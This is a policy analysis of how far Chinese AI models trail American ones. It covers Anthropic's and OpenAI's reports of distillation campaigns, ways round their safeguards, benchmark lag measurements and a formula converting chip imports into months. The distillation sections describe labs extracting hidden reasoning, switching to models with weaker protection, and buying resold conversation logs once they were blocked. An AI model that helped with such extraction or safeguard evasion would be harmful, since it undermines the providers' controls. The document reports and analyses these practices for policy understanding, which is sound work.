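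By September, the list had grown to seven labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds Alibaba, Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
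| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

Anthropic measured these figures itself. It competes with the accused labs and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check most of the account data behind the figures. Google and OpenAI have made similar accusations, which makes it more likely that the practice is common, though the three companies share the same interest. The counts also overstate how much of the material went into training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up text it already had.

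Even so, the quantities are large compared with what distillation needs. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax's exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens in each. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text used to pre-train V3.

Anthropic argues that distillation is a reason to keep the chip controls, because copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. For the step of learning from the answers, the arithmetic doesn't support this. V3 needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, so one pass through 100 billion tokens would take:

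100 billion ÷ 1 trillion × 180,000 = 18,000 chip-hours ≈ 9 hours on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

The compute-heavy part, producing good answers, happened on Anthropic's chips. Distillation thus lets a lab get more capability from its own chips, but the lab still needs plenty of compute to pre-train a capable student model and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

Chinese labs also used Claude for research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help design model architectures and build reinforcement learning tasks, and Z.ai used it to grade training data. This gives a lab with few chips some of the benefit of AI researchers without using its own chips to run them, but the leading labs get the same help from their own stronger, unreleased models.

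### Can American labs block it?

The American labs have responded by making their models harder to copy. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is much less useful for training than the full text, and Anthropic blocks requests that look like distillation and bans the accounts behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the company stopped an attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract reasoning that its models don't show to users.

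Some of these defences seem to work. Anthropic says Z.ai wanted to copy the computer-security skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because of the safeguards. None of the campaigns Anthropic found involved its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expects blocking to have a limited effect. Ordinary Chinese users, including students and programmers, also want American models, and an industry of resellers supplies them at prices as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records. As long as the resellers have paying customers, they produce training data as a by-product, and a lab can buy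 it without using an American company's service.

The count of Alibaba's exchanges supports this view. Uren reports that Anthropic earlier told American lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate, while Anthropic was already banning accounts.

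By November the safeguards against distillation were having more effect. Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with Moonshot, that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had therefore started to distil from Google's and Meta's latest models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Reuters's sources also partly blamed the safeguards for a late release at Z.ai. A determined lab can move to whichever strong model has the weakest protection, so blocking will work well only if every leading developer does it. A developer could also withhold its best model, but it would lose the customers who pay for it.

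### What remains of a tenfold gap

Epoch AI guesses that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can use all the routes together to shrink the gap several-fold, but can't close it. Nearly all of that gain comes from distillation, since new inventions and published ideas help the leader at least as much. If "several-fold" means three to five times, a tenfold gap becomes a 2- to 3.5-fold gap. In the basic example with 15-fold yearly growth, the lag would then be 3 to 5 months instead of 10.

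Epoch AI calls this figure a weak guess. It is based on a few benchmarks and rough comparisons of model sizes, and it predates both the larger campaigns of summer 2026 and the stronger defences that followed, which push the figure in opposite directions.

According to the lag formula, imported chips shorten a lab's lag by as much with distillation as without it. If distillation multiplies whatever compute a lab has by four, doubling the lab's chips still doubles its effective compute and removes about 3 months from the lag. Chips may matter more as a lab nears the frontier, because it has less left to copy and has to make further progress through its own training and experiments.

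The estimate would prove too low if a lab with about a tenth of the leaders' total compute repeatedly reached broad new capabilities first, on tests written after it trained its models. A single win wouldn't be enough, because American labs sometimes hold back their strongest models. The estimate would also prove too low if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the teacher's abilities across many fields, which Epoch AI says would surprise it. The same is true if a Chinese lab found a major new method and kept it secret, since savings from published methods help everyone.

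The estimate could also be too high, and the new defences offer a way to check. In the basic example, a Chinese lab that completely lost a fourfold saving from distillation would fall about 6 months further behind. If the defences held for a year and the lag barely changed, the saving must have been much smaller. But the American rule on rented chips took effect in the same month that reports of slower distillation appeared, so if Chinese labs do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the rule or the slower distillation caused it.

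## What happened to Chinese models as access to chips changed?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by about half a year. The lag didn't change in any obvious way when the United States tightened or loosened its chip controls, but it can only be measured roughly, and researchers testing the same model can reach estimates that differ by several months.

### How to measure a lag

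To say when a capability first appeared, researchers need a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark won't do, because strong models soon score close to 100% on easy tests and weak models score near zero on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method originally developed for comparing students' exam results. In its simplest form, every model has a capability, every question has a difficulty, and:

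chance of solving a question = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the ECI applies this method to whole benchmarks and adds a second number for each, which measures how steeply scores rise with capability. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

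A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first American model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 falls just short of that, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, beats it with 153.5, so:

18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days ≈ 5 months

This is the shortest reasonable estimate of the lag, because Gemini 3 Pro scored well above K2.6. Counting from GPT-5, the last big advance that scored below K2.6, would make the lag more than 8 months. Some researchers avoid choosing a reference model by fitting a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measuring the time between the lines.

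### The measurements so far

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. The capability gap was still large, averaging 8 points, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

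The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale to V4 Pro's 800. A 400-point lead on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good, and it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

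Governments also separately track how well models can attack computer systems, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag of open-weight models on these tasks at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, matched a Claude model from June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a lag near the top of the British range.

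The shortest lags are for Moonshot's two latest models, measured on a different index. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, appeared on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests, which compare the web pages that models build. Using the research firm Artificial Analysis's index, which is weighted towards practical tasks, scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used the same index and put K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

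| Measurement | Models compared | Method | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | Open-weight and closed | ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | Similar tests | 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
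| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cybersecurity tests | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | ECI, estimated from early results | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cybersecurity tests | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | Artificial Analysis index | About 3 |

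### Why they disagree

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests. K3 is about a month and a half behind on one index and about five months behind on the other. Agent tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of Chinese labs, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

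The gap was even wider in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. On a test of building attacks on the Chrome browser's software, the strongest models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. These results are preliminary and come from a few benchmarks, but the gaps are large.

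Developers also choose which results to publish and may tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro did about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets of questions that weren't public.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of competition mathematics | 96–97% | 96–100% |
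| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 44% | 78% |

The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the two models. The gap on the non-public tests could mean that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to the public ones, but it doesn't prove this, because the non-public tests also measure different skills. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. However, the developer's and CAISI's estimates also differed for GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old, while CAISI put it six months behind.

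The lag also depends on whether models count before their public release. In January 2026, Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep many models to themselves, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 was three months behind by o3's release date and seven months behind by its announcement.

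A backward-looking lag also misses new American leads. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, well above K3's 155.5, but K3's measured lag would be the same if Mythos Preview didn't exist. A forward-looking lag estimates how long Chinese labs will take to reach the current American leader. By extrapolating trend lines, scaling01 forecasts 9 to 11 months for Mythos Preview, about twice K3's backward-looking lag, though this forecast is less certain than the measured lag.

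### Did the lag follow the controls?

The table shows lags by the simple method for Chinese models that set a new national record on the ECI when they appeared. They use Epoch AI's scores, except that K3's score is scaling01's estimate.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to match it | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 |
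| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 Pro, February or March 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart and scored within two points of each other, but their lags behind American models differ by three months. This is because American progress comes in jumps, and K2.6 scored just high enough for its lag to be counted from a later jump. The ranking of Chinese models is uncertain too. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but it scored slightly below the Qwen3 model from July on the ECI.

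This scatter is about as large as the effect we are looking for. According to the lag formula, halving a lab's compute would add roughly 3 to 4 months to its lag at the growth rates most researchers use. An export control could cause a delay that large and still be hard to detect from a handful of releases.

The changes in chip access don't match the changes in the lag well either. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls of October 2022, so it doesn't cover the period before them. The lag lengthened between July and December 2025, after the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April. But Nvidia designed the H20 for serving users, and the lag had shortened again by January without any large new supply of legal chips. The H200 rule of January 2026 can't explain the short lags that followed it, because the first sizeable shipments reached the mainland in August, after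 K3 came out.

Four years of controls have not left Chinese labs further behind, as opponents can point out, but supporters can answer that the labs might have drawn level without them. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, backed the supporters' argument at the conference where Tang spoke. He said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute and that serving customers used up most of what Chinese labs had. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the lag formula predicts that a gap of that size would put Chinese labs 10 to 20 months behind. The measured lags are much shorter, so either something else is helping Chinese labs or the formula is wrong.

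### What else was changing

Labs can keep training models on chips they bought before a sales ban. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it 13 months after the chip became unavailable in November 2023. Any effect of a ban on models is therefore likely to appear a year or more later, and the rules may have changed again by then.

Smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while legal supply shrank. It is still hard to know what compute a given lab uses. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers with chips that the United States bans from China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256. At 30% utilisation, those chips would take more than four years to complete a final training run the size of K3's,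 so this deal alone could not have produced K3.

Legally rented compute probably mattered more. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute, according to Kok and colleagues. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. If so, K3's success depended on a route that the controls left open until November 2026, which makes it a poor example of what China can do without imports.

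*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, July 2026) described allegations that K3 relied on both distillation and export-controlled chips. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and suggested that large-scale distillation might have begun around then. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate, because catching up is easier than leading and the index tests skills that labs can easily practise.

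Chinese labs could copy the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 without a larger pre-training run, and once they had, training compute and scores were less closely related. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, though it calls the Grok figure speculative. K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about a ninetieth of the estimated compute. Having more chips doesn't guarantee a lead either, since scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026.

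Stockpiling, smuggling and renting weakened the export controls even after they took effect, so Chinese labs had a good supply of foreign compute for most of this period. Distillation and new methods made up for some of the compute they did lose. The steady lag of Chinese models therefore doesn't show that chips are unimportant.

### November 2026

The rental rule that took effect on 19 November is the strongest test so far of how much Chinese models depend on foreign chips, because it targets the foreign compute that the most successful Chinese start-up uses. Unlike the rules on the H20 or H200, it also applies to chips that labs are already using. But it took effect just as American companies were getting better at blocking distillation, so the effects of the two changes may be hard to separate.

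*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, draws on people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later.

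| Event | Status in early December 2026 | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot drops a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | Happened | Rental rule |
| Moonshot starts distilling from Google's and Meta's models | Happened, according to one source | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Happened | Partly safeguards |
| GLM-5.5 slips to 2027 | Expected if the rule limits Z.ai's compute | Rental rule |
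| Moonshot's release interval doubles | Expected if it loses all overseas compute | Rental rule |

The rental rule can't have caused much of GLM-5.5's delay so far, because it took effect 11 days before the end of the month in which Z.ai had planned to release the model. Blocked distillation may not explain all of the delay either, because larger training runs often take longer than planned. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November.

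The cancelled deal is the clearest effect of the chip rule so far. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped it in the week the US government announced the rule. We can estimate roughly what Moonshot lost. In late November, renting one Nvidia B300 cost about $7.19 an hour, according to a price index quoted by The Business Times. At 30% utilisation, the deal would have bought:

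$150 million ÷ $7.19 ≈ 21 million chip-hours ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about twice K3's final training run. But the final run is usually a fifth or less of a project's compute, so the deal would have covered less than half of a project like K3. Long contracts usually cost less per hour than the index price, which would raise the amount of compute the deal could buy. Moonshot also needs more compute than before. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company's next major model would be significantly larger than K3.

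The rental price fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, another early sign that Chinese customers may have been leaving the market. A fall that small could easily have other causes.

Moonshot's forecast is less certain than its cancelled deal. It assumes that the company loses access entirely, but the US government may grant some licences. Constantin reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also covers Europe, so any large deal there would need a licence. The sources are anonymous, and Chinese labs have a reason to make the rule look harmful while the US government is still collecting comments on it.

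If the forecast is right, Kimi K4 would arrive in about July 2027 instead of January. If, for illustration, K4 would have been 5 months behind the frontier in January, about the same as K3, releasing the same model in July would put Moonshot 11 months behind. Moonshot might use the extra time to improve K4, and it could release smaller updates in between, as it did with K3.1 Pro. China's overall lag would grow by less than Moonshot's if DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance released a better model first.

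None of the lags measured so far can show the effect of the rental rule. K3.1 Pro came out in October, so its three-month lag in December reflects the compute that Moonshot had before the rule. The first useful evidence will be the release dates and scores of GLM-5.5 and K4.

Comparing the two labs may help separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation. Both lost some access to American models, but Moonshot trains its models on compute rented abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot's K4 is delayed much longer than Z.ai's GLM-5.5, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause, but if the delays are about the same, blocked distillation becomes a better explanation. The comparison will be imperfect because the rule could also delay Z.ai, and the two companies differ in money, staff and the size of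 the models they are attempting.

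## How many months would imported chips take off the lag?

Measured lags jump by several months from one Chinese model to the next, so they can't show how much a particular shipment of chips reduced the lag. By a rough estimate from the lag formula, the H200s China received by October 2026 cut the country's lag by less than a week, and the maximum number American rules allow would have cut it by less than two months. A single lab could gain much more. All the foreign compute China had bought, smuggled or rented by the end of 2025 took roughly 5 to 10 months off the lag.

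### Estimates in compute

Most published estimates of what imports are worth stop at compute and never reach months. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) asks how the AI compute made in 2026 would divide between the two countries. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. The lower figure assumes that everyone calculates with 8-bit numbers. The higher one assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which triples the speed of Nvidia's B300 and which the H200 doesn't support. If China could buy as many H200s as it wanted, the advantage would fall to between 4.0 and 1.3 times at 8 bits, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times at 4 bits. (IFP's summary gives the whole range as 6.7 to 1.2.)

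With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, cutting the American advantage from 21 times to 4 would take about 7 months off the lag, and cutting it from 49 times to 2.1 would take off about 14. But these ratios cover only one year's chips, and Chinese labs also train on the chips they already have. IFP's scenarios also involve far more H200s than anyone has approved. If American supply stayed the same, cutting the advantage from 21 times to 4 would require China to import about 2.6 million H100e, roughly three times the American cap.

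The starting point of 21 to 49 is also too high because it leaves out smuggling. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) applied a similar method to the B30A, a half-size version of the B300 that President Trump declined to export. The study put the American advantage at 31 times with no exports or smuggling, and at a little under 12 times if smugglers diverted 4% of American production. Legal B30A sales would have cut the advantage to 4 times or less, and in the most aggressive case China would have pulled slightly ahead.

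IAPS used a low baseline when it found that the 890,000 chips allowed under the January 2026 rule would raise China's processing power by more than 250%. China already had about 2 million H100e inside its borders, so the baseline must be a year's new supply, which Epoch AI later estimated to be much larger. With Epoch's figure for Huawei alone as the baseline, the same shipment would raise new supply by about 100%, and by less once we add Huawei's domestic rivals.

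| What the 890,000 chips are compared with | H100e (estimated) | Increase | Months gained at 15-fold growth (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Chinese supply in 2026, as IAPS's figure implies | Under 360,000 | Over 250% | 5.6 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 101% | 3.1 |
| Output of all Chinese makers in 2026 | 1.1 million | 81% | 2.6 |
| All compute inside China at the end of 2025 | 2.0 million | 45% | 1.6 |
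| The same, plus compute rented abroad | 2.8 million | 32% | 1.2 |

The estimates of Chinese output were too low partly because the HBM shortage held Huawei back less than expected. IFP calculated that Chinese factories would make enough HBM in 2026 for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. But Huawei still had Korean memory in stock, and it put slower memory into half of the year's chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) still estimated in March that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies only 250,000 H100e.

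The number of months saved is best calculated from the stock of chips, because labs keep using old chips. According to IFP, labs have used each recent generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. But if a lab uses its old chips to serve customers and trains only on new ones, the right answer is nearer the top of the table.

McGuire considered a larger sale of 3 million H200s in 2026. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei, that would give China more compute than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. McGuire describes this as a boost of two to three years, but that refers to China's chip production, not to the lag of its models. Added to the 2 million H100e that China already had, 3 million more would take about 4 months off the lag. A gain equal to years of chip production can take only months off the lag because China's chip production grows slowly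 while effective compute at the frontier grows very fast.

### Forecasts in months

The few forecasts that give the lag directly in months don't separate the effect of chips from other factors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. It puts the current lead at "at least several months", so the two policies together would add perhaps half a year to a year and a half.

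Anthropic also cites a study that found stronger restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The lag formula converts that gap to 11 months at 15-fold yearly growth and 14 months at 7.5-fold growth, so the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible. A 24-month lead would need a gap in effective compute of 56 times at the slower rate and 225 times at the faster one. A gap that large could open if AI systems sped up research much more at the leading labs than at the followers, as Anthropic expects. But if the followers' research sped up just as much, the faster progress would shorten the lead in months.

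Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and has long campaigned for the controls. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who also favours controls, treated the same range as an upper limit. Fortune (2025) reports his view that even the strictest export controls would not keep the United States ahead by "more than a year or two".

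### Four worked cases

To find what a change in compute is worth, we only need the ratio of compute with the chips to compute without them:

months gained = 12 × ln(compute with the chips ÷ compute without them) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The base for the whole country is about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. That total follows from Epoch AI's finding that 660,000 smuggled H100e were about a third of China's compute, and it leaves out rented chips. For the full American cap at 15-fold growth:

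12 × ln(2.89 ÷ 2.0) ÷ ln(15) = 12 × 0.368 ÷ 2.708 ≈ 1.6 months

The table repeats this for three other cases, and then with less favourable assumptions. The last column assumes that domestic chips do only half as much training per H100e as Nvidia's, which is the low end of the published evidence. For the single labs, it also assumes that the lab's own chips are Ascends and that the chips it gains or loses are Nvidia's.

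| Case | 15-fold growth | 7.5-fold growth | 15-fold growth, domestic chips half as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| China receives 90,000 H200s | 6 days gained | 8 days gained | 7 or 8 days gained |
| China receives the full cap of 890,000 | 1.6 months gained | 2.2 months gained | 2.0 months gained |
| One lab gets five times its compute | 7.1 months gained | 9.6 months gained | 9.7 months gained |
| One lab loses rented chips that were half its compute | 3.1 months lost | 4.1 months lost | 4.9 months lost |

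All of these are estimates that inherit the formula's weaknesses, above all its assumption that equal effective compute means equal capability.

Nvidia's accounts suggest China bought 90,000 chips before shipments stopped. They added less than 5% to the country's stock, too little to show up in any benchmark. Beijing kept most of the rest out, which by this estimate set Chinese labs back about 1.4 months. If it let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, the labs would regain about 1.1 months.

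A delayed shipment shortens the lag by less. Chinese makers will have added about 1.1 million H100e to the stock during 2026, and with that larger stock, the full cap would shorten the lag by only 1.1 months. The gain shrinks over time unless sales grow each year.

The formula compares China's lag with and without imported chips, and the lag could grow in both cases. If the leading labs' compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, China's 2 million H100e would have to grow to 5 million to keep pace. Domestic production alone would bring the total to 3.1 million, which would lengthen the lag by almost 3 months if methods improve threefold. Importing the full cap would bring it to about 4 million, and the lag would still lengthen by 1.3 months. These estimates leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI chips has been falling, which is consistent with this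 arithmetic. China therefore needs a large flow of foreign chips just to keep the lag from growing.

The effect of losing rented compute depends on how much a lab rents. ChinaTalk estimates that China as a whole rents about 1 million of its 2.8 million H100e, and losing all of that would add about 2 months to the lag. King estimated that even a modest share of American cloud compute could raise China's total by more than 60%, which also converts to about 2 months. A lab that rents three quarters of its compute would fall back 6 months if it lost access. Moonshot expects to wait about six months longer between major models if it loses its overseas chips, which fits the formula if roughly three quarters of its compute is abroad. Moonshot hasn't published the real share.

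The same method gives a figure for everything China has imported. Domestic chips made up about 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese labs could use at the end of 2025. Losing the rest would cut their compute by a factor of 3.1:

12 × ln(3.1) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 5 months

At 7.5-fold growth, the figure rises to about 7 months, or about 10 if domestic chips are also only half as useful. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months between 2023 and 2025, so with domestic chips alone they might have trailed by 12 to 17. That range still slightly overestimates China's own industry, because most Ascends of that period contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory.

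### How much the quality of the chips matters

Weak domestic chips raise the value of imports, but not by much. Importing the full cap would take 1.6 months off the lag if an H100e of Ascends is as good as an H100e of Nvidia chips, and 2.6 months if Ascends are no use for training. The true figure is between the two. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Its peak speed is 76% of an H100's, so each H100e of 910Cs would do about 80% as much work as an H100. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests that it might take 300,000 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s. That is close to the ratio of their peak speeds, so it allows almost nothing for lower utilisation of the 910Cs.

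Price matters even less. IFP estimates that a Chinese lab could build a training cluster of H200s as fast as an American cluster of B300s for about 50% more, if both use 8-bit arithmetic.

A switch to 4-bit training would change this. The H200 can store numbers in 4 bits but has to do the arithmetic in 8, so an H200 cluster would provide only about a fifth as much training per dollar as a B300 cluster. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 4-bit arithmetic at about a seventh of the B300's speed, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as an H200 at 8 bits. The H200 would keep its much faster memory, but it would do raw arithmetic no faster than the chip Huawei already makes. In December 2025, IFP found no company using 4-bit arithmetic in a way that sped up the training of large models.

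### Why one lab gains more than the country

The same 100,000 chips can be worth 7 months to one buyer and less than one month to another. A lab with 25,000 H100e that bought 100,000 H200s, the most that the United States reportedly allows one customer, would have five times its old compute. A company that already had 500,000 H100e would gain only 20%, or 0.8 months. (Both labs are illustrative.)

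The small lab's gain doesn't necessarily shorten China's lag, which is measured from the best Chinese model. If the small lab was 9 months behind the best Chinese lab, a 7-month gain would leave it 2 months behind, and China's lag wouldn't change. Chips shorten the lag most when they go to a lab that is near the top but short of compute, which fairly describes Moonshot or DeepSeek.

China's national total is also less impressive next to single American companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all the AI chips in China, after quadrupling its compute in each of the two previous years. Another Epoch AI estimate puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at fewer than 4 million. A Chinese lab with 100,000 H100e (illustrative) has a seventeenth of OpenAI's compute and would trail it by more than a year. Even without new imports, if Beijing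 gathered half of the country's chips into one project, that project would have more than half of OpenAI's compute and would trail it by 2 or 3 months.

That possibility is central to the forecast by the AI Futures Project, which published a detailed scenario of AI development through 2028. The forecast gave America five times China's compute but put China only 3 to 6 months behind. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and ends with 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the largest American project has 15% to 20%. By the formula, that gap of 1.5 to 2 times amounts to a lag of about 2 to 3 months. If American methods also reached China six months late, the lag would be about 4 to 5.5 months, within the forecast range.

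CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also predicts that the Chinese government will build clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one lab comes close to parity with American labs. Imports would make this easier. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March 2026. DeepSeek couldn't legally buy that many under the reported limit per customer, so someone would have to combine the allowances of three or four companies. In McGuire's larger sale, four companies would each receive 750,000 H200s in one year, enough for a data centre nearly three times the size of the biggest one operating in late 2025.

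The formula leaves out the difficulty of pooling existing chips. They belong to competing companies, and many of them are serving customers whose service would suffer if the chips were diverted. They are also of different makes and in different cities, which makes them hard to combine for one training run. A new shipment of identical H200s avoids most of these problems because it can all go to one building. That is a reason to think a large shipment would be worth more than its share of the national stock suggests.

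### What the leader loses

Selling chips to China can also shorten the lag by slowing the leader, if it takes chips away from American buyers. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM and a B200 carries eight of the same kind. If memory makers can't produce any more:

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s not made

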